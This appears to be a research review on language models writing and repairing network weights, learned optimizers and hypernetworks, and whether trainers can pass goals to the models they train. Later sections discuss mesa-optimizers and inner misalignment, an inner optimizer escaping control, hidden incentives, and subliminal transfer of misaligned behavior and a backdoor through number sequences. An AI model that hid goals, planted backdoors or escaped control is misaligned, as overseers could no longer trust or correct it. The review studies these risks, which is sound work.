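Astra also wrote networks to play three miniature Atari games, using only the games' rules and source code. Its Breakout network averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained with PPO for 500 million steps. The two were close on Asterix (53.2 for Astra and 55.2 for PPO), and PPO was clearly better on Seaquest (53.1 and 88.9).

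In these cases, the language model writes a program in the form of a network. In Breakout, Astra worked out that the paddle should move to where the ball will land, then chose weights that calculate that position. Kundu found that every control network Claude repaired or wrote implements a textbook method. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reconstructed 21 small language-task networks from an earlier project of this kind and found that 99% of their weights were exactly zero. Of the rest, 95% were small integers or powers of two. Gradient descent almost never produces such weights. A second replication, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), also describes the models as compiling programs into weights. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a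 digit classifier and recognized hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

In *Physics2Weight*, Sato, Shimada and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design and write small networks that solve equations from physics. For the heat equation, which has a known exact solution, the written network's error was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a network trained by gradient descent. For Burgers' equation, which describes a simple fluid, the written network was again closer to the true solution, with an error of 0.015 against 0.047. But it violated the equation itself far more, with a mean squared violation of about 14 against 0.004.

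It also suggests comparing the network with the same strategy written as ordinary code, a comparison Maier found missing from the original experiments. If a short program plays Breakout equally well, the network adds little.

### A tractor controller written from zero

The most careful comparison with gradient descent is in Oksanen's *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which uses a network with 253 weights to steer a tractor along a path. Every 0.05 seconds, the network takes in the tractor's position, its steering angle and the path ahead, and outputs how fast to turn the wheels.

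GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each started with all 253 weights at zero and could make 25 proposals. They couldn't run code. After each proposal, a simulator drove 64 paths and returned the average errors and a recording of one drive. The score below is the average sideways error in centimeters plus 200 times the share of failed paths, where a path fails if the tractor strays more than two meters. Lower is better:

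| Controller | Simulation used | Score | Failures on 512 new paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy from zero (median of 5 runs) | 1,000 evaluations | 257.9 | 512 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 from zero | 25 evaluations | 7.0 | 0 |
| Pure pursuit, a standard hand-designed method | Tuning of one setting | 7.0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra from zero | 25 evaluations | 4.9 | 0 |
| PPO from almost-zero weights (median of 98 runs) | 20 million steps | 4.9 | 0 to 4 |
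| PPO from scratch (best of 6 runs) | 20 million steps | 3.4 | 0 |
| PPO starting from Astra's controller (best run) | 20 million steps | 3.1 | 0 |
| PPO starting from another tractor's network (best run) | 20 million steps | 2.8 | 0 |

PPO, which uses gradient descent, produced the most accurate controllers. Its lead comes partly from choosing the best of several runs, since Astra's single session did about as well as the median PPO run from near zero. PPO also used much more simulation. A 60-meter path at one meter per second takes 1,200 steps, so Astra's 25 evaluations on 64 paths took at most 1.9 million steps, about a tenth of one PPO run.

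The starting point matters too. When every weight is zero, every gradient in this network is zero too, so PPO can't begin without added noise. The language models didn't need the noise because they designed the controller before filling in the numbers. Both wrote an inner loop that controls the steering angle and an outer loop that corrects the tractor's position, using only about 50 of the 253 weights. Both controllers steered the real tractor without human intervention, with errors of the same order as pure pursuit's.

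Oksanen also gave both models a network that PPO had trained for a different tractor. On the new tractor, it failed 352 of the 512 paths. Astra adjusted the network and eliminated the failures. Fable set 227 of the weights to zero and wrote its own controller into the rest, which failed one path. So a "repair" may keep almost nothing that gradient descent learned. Feedback also mattered. When Fable had to repair the network without any simulation, only two of ten attempts worked.

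PPO improved Astra's controller from 4.9 to 3.1, so writing a network can be combined with training it, at least in this case. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* found the opposite on unpublished games, where a single standard PPO update removed most of a written network's success.

### How large the networks can be

Without tools, language models handle only small networks reliably. Oksanen collects the limits from the first follow-up studies. In Liu and Yang's study, Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Sato and colleagues had Claude write networks for physics equations, and these had at most 501 weights. The limits depend on the task. Astra named the game that a network of 17,253 weights plays, which requires only a rough impression of the weights. Goedecke (2026) showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural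 network weights* that three lines of code turn that network's first layer into a picture from which a person could guess the game.

The length of the text is itself an obstacle. Kundu measured about 4.6 tokens per weight when printing weights to three decimals. At that rate, the weights of a language model with 0.8 billion parameters would take about 3.7 billion tokens.

For a large network, the language model therefore writes code that sets many weights by formula. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues for judging this ability separately from reading and writing raw numbers. Claude wrote code that set the 1.48 million weights of a network that plays Go on a small board. The network won 85% to 94% of its games against three weak opponents trained with PPO.

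*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks, with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 for writing networks from scratch but only 0.40 for repairing existing ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.86 and 0.57, though it did not attempt the four repairs that were hardest to run. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero. No system came close to matching a gradient-based fix when repairing a language model.

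### The same repair without a language model

The best-known repair of a language model was made to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. This happened on 93% of problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test, so the model solved only 7.9%. Astra had a Python session and could request 50 batches of forward passes, which run the model on practice problems without computing gradients. Astra found a direction in the model's activations that stays active during loops and subtracted it from 131,072 weights in two layers, which raised the score to 48.1%.

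A method that uses no language model did better. Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, treat the repair as an optimization problem. They look for a change Δ to a layer's weights that minimizes

γ · dose(Δ) + collateral(Δ) + λ · (number of weights changed)

The dose is the change in the layer's output along the loop direction, and it should be strongly negative. The loop direction is adjusted so that the same change also nudges the model towards finishing its answer. The collateral is the change in the layer's output on text where the model is reasoning normally. The constants γ and λ set the balance. Each edit flips the sign of a weight or multiplies it by a power of two, so the program only has to select which weights to change.

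| | Astra's edit | Tree-Ising |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score in the same test | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| Batches of forward passes | 50 | 4 |
| Weights changed | 130,188 | 112,630 |
| Cost | $312 | $0.90 |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because Salloum and Ali designed their method after studying Astra's published logs, reused the two layers it had chosen and used its edit to set the dose, whereas Astra had to discover the cause of the loops. On a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, they had no such edit to copy, but the same method still raised the score on GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, from 21.6% to 69.4%.

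Other papers reached similar conclusions with different mathematics. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reproduced the repair with calculations that take about a minute each and change an eighth as many weights. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) solves for edits directly from forward-pass statistics. This method scored 0.37 on WeightBench's looping tasks, compared with 0.28 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yao still sees a role for language models in open-ended tasks, such as designing a policy from a description of a game.

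Part of the repair may need no search. When Kundu gave Claude the same model, Claude fixed the loops by changing the output stage, partly by making the choice of each token more random. The added randomness alone, which a user can imitate with a sampling setting, accounted for about a third of the improvement in mathematics. All of these repairs removed an obstacle to using what Qwen had learned by gradient descent, and none taught it any mathematics. Neither Astra nor Claude could meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

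### Which claim weight-space programming supports

The tractor controllers written from zero are a clear case of models produced without gradients, since no one computed a gradient of their weights. But gradient descent trained the two language models that wrote them. In the car and Qwen cases, gradient descent had also trained the target models.

A network can nonetheless have a gradient-free lineage. An engineer who knows control theory could write the tractor's 50 or so weights by hand, and Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns human-written programs into transformer weights. Both methods require someone to know the algorithm already. None of the systems described here is a learned trainer with such a lineage, though evolution could in principle meta-train an optimizer that uses only loss values.

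Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimize network weights directly, in place of formulas such as Adam and Muon. So far, the evidence covers repairs of specific faults and small networks that carry out known algorithms. Pretraining a language model is different because nobody can write down the algorithm the finished network should compute.

### When a learned trainer pays for itself

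Whichever claim a learned trainer meets, it also has to be worth its cost. Let C be the cost of meta-training, R the cost of one ordinary training run, and s the fraction of R that the trainer saves each time. Then N ordinary runs cost NR, while N runs with the learned trainer cost C + N(1 − s)R. The two are equal when

N = C / (sR)

If meta-training uses as much compute as ten ordinary runs (C = 10R) and reduces the compute for each later run by 10% (s = 0.1), it breaks even after 100 runs. After 50 runs the total is 55R instead of 50R, and after 200 it is 190R instead of 200R.

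VeLO is an example of a learned optimizer with a large C. Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 TPU-months on it. If it saved 10% of the compute on runs of one TPU-month each, it would take 40,000 runs to save that much. Fewer runs would be needed if each used more compute, but VeLO becomes unreliable on the large models that such runs train.

For Celo2, C is only 4.5 GPU-hours, less than a single 100-hour run saves at s = 0.1. The difficulty is now s, which is negative whenever Celo2's slower steps add more time than it saves by taking fewer of them. In that case, no number of runs can recover the compute spent on meta-training, however small C is.

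Hypernetworks are the opposite, with a large s and a tiny R. SHINE saves about 29 seconds of fine-tuning per document, nearly all of R, so s is about 0.99. If training such a hypernetwork took 1,000 GPU-hours, it would break even after about 124,000 documents, which is a lot for one user but not for a widely used service. The formula holds only if the results are equally good, and generated adapters don't always match fine-tuned ones.

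For weight-space programming, the developer of the language model has already paid for its training and spreads that cost over all its uses, so the relevant figure is the price per network. Astra's repair of Qwen cost $312, compared with $0.90 for Tree-Ising, but the repair also supplied the knowledge behind Tree-Ising. Its price is therefore better counted as part of C for a recipe that now costs under a dollar to apply to a model of that size.

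## Which objectives a trained model could inherit from its trainer

Cost isn't the only consideration in choosing a learned trainer. An outer loop shaped the trainer to score well on a meta-objective, and some of that shaping might carry over into the goals of the models it trains. Four things are easy to confuse here:

| | Celo2 training a language model | DiscoRL training a game-playing agent |
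|---|---|---|
| Meta-objective | Low average loss on four small image tasks | High returns on the discovery games |
| Loss given to the target model | Error in predicting the next token | Distance from the meta-network's targets |
| Biases of the trainer (which solutions it favors among those with equally low loss) | Largely unknown | Largely unknown |
| Goals of the target model | Whatever it pursues when it acts, if anything | Whatever it pursues when it acts, if anything |

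Nobody expects a language model trained with the learned optimizer Celo2 to acquire the goal of classifying small images, the task Celo2 was meta-trained on. The meta-objective plays no direct part in the language model's training, so it can affect the model's goals only through the loss or the trainer's biases. When the trainer is a learned optimizer, people write the loss, so the meta-objective can affect the model's goals only through the optimizer's biases.

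### Learned optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

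The learning algorithm that produces a model is the base optimizer, and its loss or reward is the base objective. If the model itself runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two match inner alignment.

Celo2 is a learned optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because its small network turns gradient statistics into an update direction without comparing alternatives. A network that solved mazes by internally trying several routes and picking the shortest would be a mesa-optimizer, but it wouldn't count as a learned optimizer because it doesn't change any network's weights.

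Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a case that is arguably both. *RL²* and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, from 2016, each used an outer loop to train a recurrent network on many tasks until it could learn a new one with its weights frozen. As with a learned optimizer, the outer loop selected for the ability to learn. But the learning takes place in the network's activations, and both papers concluded that the network was running its own learning algorithm. It is a learned optimizer only in a loose sense, because it doesn't update any weights.

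A trainer doesn't have to be a mesa-optimizer to influence the goals of its target models. The argument for concern has four premises:

1. Many solutions fit the training loss about equally well, including solutions with different goals.
2. The trainer influences which of them the target model reaches.
3. Meta-training shaped this influence for something other than the target model's task.
4. The influence can extend to goals or values.

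If all four steps hold, a model could end up with goals that nobody put into its loss or its data. There is good evidence that many solutions exist and that optimizers affect which one a model reaches. The evidence about meta-training comes from small experiments, and the last step, that this influence extends to goals, is conjecture for learned optimizers.

### Many solutions fit the same loss

A model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 3. The loss, (w₁ + 2w₂ − 3)², is zero at every point (w₁, w₂) on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 3, including (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0.6, 1.2). Given new inputs 1 and 0, these three solutions output 3, 1 and 0.6.

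Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about goals. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in its training mazes are red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. They act differently only when the doors are blue and something else is red.

Large networks have this freedom in practice, at least on noisy data. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. They tested all 12 combinations of four architectures and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) on 564,795 held-out observations. Of the 66 possible pairs of combinations, 59 had statistically indistinguishable errors, but the networks often made different predictions.

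### The trainer influences which solution is reached

In the two-weight example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore moves w₂ twice as far and ends at (0.6, 1.2). Adam divides out the size of each gradient, so it moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). Neither formula refers to the new input, but the model outputs 0.6 for that input if trained with gradient descent and 1 if trained with Adam.

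Cortesi and colleagues tested for this effect by giving different optimizers the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the resulting networks differed from each other 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeated runs of either optimizer did. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Stock data readily allows different predictions with similar errors, since none of the networks did better than a simple linear formula.

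The optimizer can also determine which features of the data a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel added at a position that indicated the label. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the pixel's position indicated the wrong digit. Networks trained with SGD mostly classified these pictures by the shape of the digit, while those trained with Muon mostly classified them by the pixel.

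SGD can also rely on such a shortcut more than Muon does. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon became better than SGD at recognizing digits without it. They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest feature first while Muon learns all of them at once, so SGD does better only while the digit is the stronger feature. A similar experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which used a colored patch as the shortcut, fits this explanation. When the colors were switched in the test, networks trained with SGD scored 66.6% and those trained with Adam scored 86%.

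In another test, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a network seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output but trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Trained with SGD, the network learned the shared rule and handled the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the rest.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, not only for speed. In one of its examples, a network learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task one after another. It forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for interactions between weights, than with SGD or AdamW.

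All of these optimizers are hand-designed. For learned optimizers, the most direct evidence comes from studies of symmetry. A hidden unit with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The weights (1, 4) and (2, 2) give the same output for every x, because doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. The loss is therefore constant under this kind of rescaling, so the gradient has no component in that direction. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² at its initial value, so a run that starts at (1, 4) can never reach (2, 2).

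*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2024) measured how far different optimizers depart from constraints of this kind. When the LSTM optimizer designed by Andrychowicz and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one hidden layer, its updates broke the constraints much more than those of SGD or Adam. A shorter version, *Investigation into Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers (Student Abstract)* (Sobotka and Šimánek, 2024), reports that it broke them most in the early steps. Lion, the formula found by automated search, broke them more gradually but eventually went further. Penalizing these departures during meta-training made the learned optimizer much slower, so breaking the constraints seems to be part of what makes it fast.

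Learned optimizers can evidently take paths that SGD can't, but this doesn't show that they end at different functions. A move along a symmetry leaves the network's output unchanged and affects only later training steps. For example, a small gradient step from (1, 4) changes the output about twice as much as the same step from (2, 2). The studies did not compare what the finished networks compute. Learned optimizers do appear to affect what a finished network computes in some cases, such as the vision transformer that needed stronger augmentation with them than with AdamW.

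### Meta-training shaped the influence for other ends

In a 2019 paper, Metz and colleagues meta-trained the same design of learned optimizer twice, once to minimize the target model's training loss and once to minimize its validation loss. The first version reduced the training loss quickly, but its target models overfitted and did poorly on test data. The second led to a lower test loss. Both optimizers used gradients of the training loss, so the difference between the target models came from the meta-objective.

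Here the effect of the meta-objective was intended, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied unintended effects in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. Ordinary training usually ignores the second option because each gradient step reduces error on current data without accounting for how the model affects later data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it.

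In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a model predicts two random numbers with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is 0. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, this raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. Models trained with SGD alone almost never learned to do this. When population-based training was added as an outer loop, without changing the loss, they often did, especially in large populations.

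In a second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and never cooperate. However, it often cooperated when training included an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and by more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows only that an outer loop can amplify the effect. As a remedy, the researchers moved the models between copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own changes. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

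These experiments show that an outer loop can make a model respond to effects that its own loss leaves out, but not that a learned optimizer would do the same. Population-based training copies the weights of successful models, so it selects for the behavior directly. A learned optimizer is normally frozen before it trains a new model, and it would have to recreate the behavior from that model's gradients. The behavior can also appear without an outer loop. In the game, an ordinary method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards.

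### From influence to goals

The best evidence that a meta-objective can affect what a model pursues comes from learned rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step it wasn't hungry. Water added no fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers had an animal learn from each of 3,240 reward functions and measured its fitness over its lifetime.

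The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. It therefore penalized thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made animals drink so much that they ate too little.

The penalty is a proxy that helps because thirsty animals in this world cannot eat. If they could, the same reward would still lead them to the water, which would reduce their fitness.

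*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced this exhaustive search with meta-gradients. A recurrent network produced rewards from the agent's whole history, and the agent learned from these rewards alone. The outer loop adjusted the network to increase the actual task reward the agent collected over its lifetime. In grid worlds, the learned rewards encouraged agents to explore places they were uncertain about and to exploit what they had found. The rewards also worked for new kinds of agents and in environments whose rules had changed, while policies copied from trained agents transferred poorly.

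In these systems, the meta-objective acts through the loss, because the trainer supplies the reward. This does not necessarily give the agent a goal, since an agent can learn habits that earn a reward without representing the reward or searching for ways to get it. As Hubinger and colleagues define the term, an agent has a mesa-objective only if it runs its own search, and neither experiment tested for that.

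A learned optimizer doesn't change the loss that people wrote, so it could influence the trained model's objective only if its biases favored one goal over another that fits the data equally well. None of the experiments described so far shows this happening.

### What a small update rule can represent

There is strong reason to doubt that current learned optimizers could pass on a value such as honesty to the models they train. The 197-parameter design receives 39 numbers about each weight, such as recent gradients, the weight's value and the step count. It receives no text, no images and no information about what the weight does. Reordering the target model's hidden units would reorder the updates in the same way. Honesty depends on how large numbers of weights work together on particular inputs, and the 39 numbers don't identify those weights.

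The number of parameters matters less here than what the inputs represent. The reward functions tested by Singh and colleagues consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. These were enough to encode a useful proxy because hunger and thirst describe the animal's situation. A rule that receives only gradient statistics has no such input, however many parameters it has.

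In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope expects the choice of optimizer to matter little for a model's values, which he thinks come mainly from the training data. He predicts that training a language model with Lion instead of Adam would have "very little impact" on how nice it is, apart from effects on how well training converges. He doesn't cite an experiment that tests this, but the prediction is reasonable.

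The objection rules out targeting a particular value, but not every kind of influence. Muon has no representation of digits or pixels, yet it changes which of them a network relies on. Suppose a language model's training data rewards both honest answers and flattering ones, and flattery is the stronger pattern early on. An optimizer that makes the model learn the strongest pattern first might produce a more flattering model. This is conjecture, and the effect would depend on the data, as it did with the bright pixel. The optimizer would pass on a preference for certain kinds of patterns, which could favor flattery in one model and honesty in another.

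Even this influence may be small for Celo2, because replacing its learned part with ordinary momentum hardly changed the final loss of a GPT-2-sized model. But the results on stock data show that models with almost equal losses can compute different functions, so confirming this would require comparing the behavior of models trained both ways.

### Trainers that receive text

The objection is much weaker for hypernetworks that turn text into weights. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork receives a language model's activations for a document, which contain information about the document's meaning, so it can link a subject in the text to a specific change in the target model's behavior. It already does this with facts, and nothing about its inputs would prevent it from doing the same with attitudes.

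A learned optimizer works step by step on a loss that people chose, and the gradient at each step reflects the remaining errors. A hypernetwork writes the adapter in one pass, and nothing corrects the result unless someone tests or retrains it. A hypernetwork could also pass one bias to every target model. Yang and colleagues found that the adapters SHINE generates for different passages are nearly the same, and nobody has established what the shared part does.

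Hypernetworks are known to have unintended effects. For example, Doc-to-LoRA's adapters can make a model worse at questions unrelated to the document, though this is a loss of ability rather than a new goal. Doc-to-LoRA also learned to imitate its own target model with the document in the prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to introduce different values. It is more plausible that such hypernetworks pass on values than that learned optimizers do, but this is still conjecture.

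Language models that write weights directly can represent almost any objective and could in principle build one into a network. So far they have done this reliably only for small networks, such as the tractor controllers, whose behavior people can test thoroughly. Language models can also pass on traits through training data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated text.

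### Evolution as an outer loop

Evolution is the most often cited example of an outer loop whose products have goals that differ from its objective. Natural selection favors organisms that spread their genes, but people care about food, comfort and company, and many choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer and the human brain as a mesa-optimizer. They suggest that proxies such as pain are much easier to act on than genetic fitness. Without pain, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury slightly reduced the child's chances of reproducing twenty years later. They offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

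Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI systems could suddenly become far more capable while the methods for keeping them aligned stop working. Supporters of the idea point to humans, whose abilities grew explosively although evolution had hardly changed their brains. Pope attributes this growth to culture, which let humans pass on some of what they learned. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but without culture most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes.

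According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To repeat evolution's result, they would have to deliberately build an inner optimizer whose loss doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, and let it run without supervision.

He also rejects evolution as evidence about misaligned goals. He argues that each modern human is a new training run, in which a brain with a learning rule and reward circuitry very similar to our ancestors' learns from different data. On this view, modern humans aren't systems that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another.

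*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. Arising by accident doesn't make an inner optimizer safer, and the optimizer needs only enough of an advantage to escape effective control, not a billionfold one. Supervision doesn't help if it is too weak, and natural selection still acts on human cultures without aligning them with reproduction. The response also argues that evolution must count as some evidence, because people would rightly be more optimistic if humans had turned out to care mostly about spreading their genes. Another response, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of Pope's essay misleading about evolutionary history.

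Both sides are mainly arguing about ordinary training, in which people write the update rule. Pope says that evolution differs from ordinary training because developers don't run an outer optimizer over inner learners that start from scratch and are then deleted. Meta-training does this, so his argument makes it look more like evolution. Celo2's outer loop, for example, started target models from random weights, trained them for up to 2,000 steps and discarded them. A frozen learned optimizer also resembles the genome in his account, since training each new target model is a fresh run of a rule that an outer loop shaped on other tasks.

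His three conditions still rule out most of the danger for learned optimizers. People write the inner loss, and they can stop or correct a run at any time. During meta-training, the inner loop also isn't billions of times more powerful than the outer loop, since Celo2's outer loop made an update after every 50 inner steps. The imbalance can become large when someone uses the finished rule. A training run of 4.5 million GPU-hours would use a million times as much compute as Celo2's meta-training without updating the rule again, but it would still follow a loss that people chose.

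The analogy with evolution is strongest for learned rewards. The agents trained by Zheng and colleagues never learned directly from the task reward, much as the brain's reward circuitry doesn't measure genetic fitness. If researchers froze such a reward and used it in a new environment, agents might learn to pursue something that no longer served the original task, like an animal that keeps returning to water it doesn't need. Evolution is a reasonable warning about learned rewards. It is much less informative about a small update rule that receives only gradient statistics, because genes can tie rewards to signals such as pain and hunger, and such a rule receives no comparable signals.

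## Experiments on traits and values passed from one model to another

In controlled experiments, researchers have passed safety rules, preferences for particular animals and rudeness from one model to another, mainly through generated weights, training text and reward scores. The experiments with generated weights used learned trainers, but the researchers chose the values in advance and trained for them. The experiments on hidden transfer used ordinary language models as teachers or judges, with hand-designed optimizers and no hypernetworks.

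### Turning safety policies into adapters

A company may want its language model to follow different safety policies for users of different ages or in different countries. Eight policies can be combined in 256 ways, so training a separate model for each combination is impractical. Putting the policies in the prompt works, but it makes every request longer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, use a hypernetwork instead:

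1. A frozen embedding model turns the text of each policy into a list of numbers.
2. Trainable attention layers combine these lists into one. A mask hides any policy that shouldn't apply.
3. An MLP turns the combined list into a LoRA adapter for seven types of matrix. Every layer of the target model receives the same adapter.
4. The adapted model answers requests without any policy text in its prompt.

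For each harmful request, Pathmanathan and Huang collected the target model's answers with the relevant policy in the prompt, with no policy, with all policies, and with all except the relevant one. They trained the hypernetwork on these answers to generate adapters that reproduce each kind of answer under the matching mask. The method is therefore a form of context distillation, like Doc-to-LoRA, with safety policies in place of a document. A second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another.

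The table gives the share of answers to held-out harmful requests that a separate classifier judged safe:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Dedicated training on the policies | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 |

On the 7B model, the generated adapter does about as well as dedicated training. The comparison with prompting is less certain. The two prompting scores also appear in the paper as the results of a different experiment, so one set may be a copying error.

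Masking a policy lowered the safety rate in most of the categories tested, so the adapters carry specific policies as well as general caution. The rate changed less for physical violence, which the unadapted model already tended to refuse to help with. Pathmanathan and Huang also masked pairs of policies that they had never masked together in training. When they masked misinformation and privacy on the 7B model, explicit reasoning about these policies fell by 77% and 52%, while reasoning about sexual content changed by only 3%. But masking privacy and sexual content changed reasoning about misinformation by 34%, although that policy was still active.

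This is direct evidence that a hypernetwork can give a target model value-like behavior. However, people had written down the values, and the tests covered only new combinations of familiar policies.

### Translating unsafe adapters into safe ones

Many people download LoRA adapters that strangers have trained for fields such as medicine or law. An adapter trained only on material from its field doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) introduce NeWTral, a system that takes in such an adapter's weights and outputs a safer version.

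NeWTral was trained on pairs of adapters, ten pairs in each of eight fields. In each pair, the second adapter was a version of the first that had also been trained on safety data. NeWTral learned to turn the first into the second, using a loss that compares only weights. Once trained, it can repair a new adapter without text, safety data or gradients, but a separate translator has to be trained for each base model.

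A single fixed correction would not be enough. The changes that made adapters safe pointed in almost unrelated directions from one field to another, with an average cosine of 0.028. NeWTral therefore combines two translators. The first, a flow-matching model, makes careful changes and preserves expertise. The second, an MLP, makes larger changes that tend to push all adapters towards the same generic safe behavior. A small router chooses a number g between 0 and 1 for each matrix:

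W_new = (1 − g) · W_careful + g · W_aggressive

The success rate of harmful requests, averaged over seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, fell from about 70% to about 13%. For the adapters trained with safety data, it was 1.4%. Accuracy on expert questions fell by 3.7 percentage points with NeWTral and by 23 with the aggressive translator alone. When Arazzi and colleagues left a field out of the translator's training, the success rate of attacks in that field rose by only 0.7 to 6.7 points on one of their measures.

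NeWTral adds the refusals that safety training would have taught the adapter. These results are sometimes described as restoring lost refusals, but the base models had never learned to refuse. Arazzi and colleagues do not claim that NeWTral can stop someone who designs an adapter to defeat it.

Like Compliance2LoRA, NeWTral is a learned trainer that outputs weights. It is relevant to the objection that an update rule can't pass on values if it receives only gradient statistics. NeWTral receives no text either, but it takes in whole matrices and learned from examples of exactly the change its designers wanted. Under those conditions, a network can alter a particular behavior without processing a description of it.

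### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated training data, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to a language model, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
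3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favorite animal in many different ways.

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs can strongly transfer the teacher's traits. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter then named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time.

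Cloud and colleagues also reported that misaligned behavior spread in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, did too. The backdoor involved names and French, but the number sequences contained neither. A student also became better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% accuracy. The best direct adjustment to the original model's activations raised its accuracy from 27.3% to only 48.8%, so the student had acquired more than a simple shift in preference.

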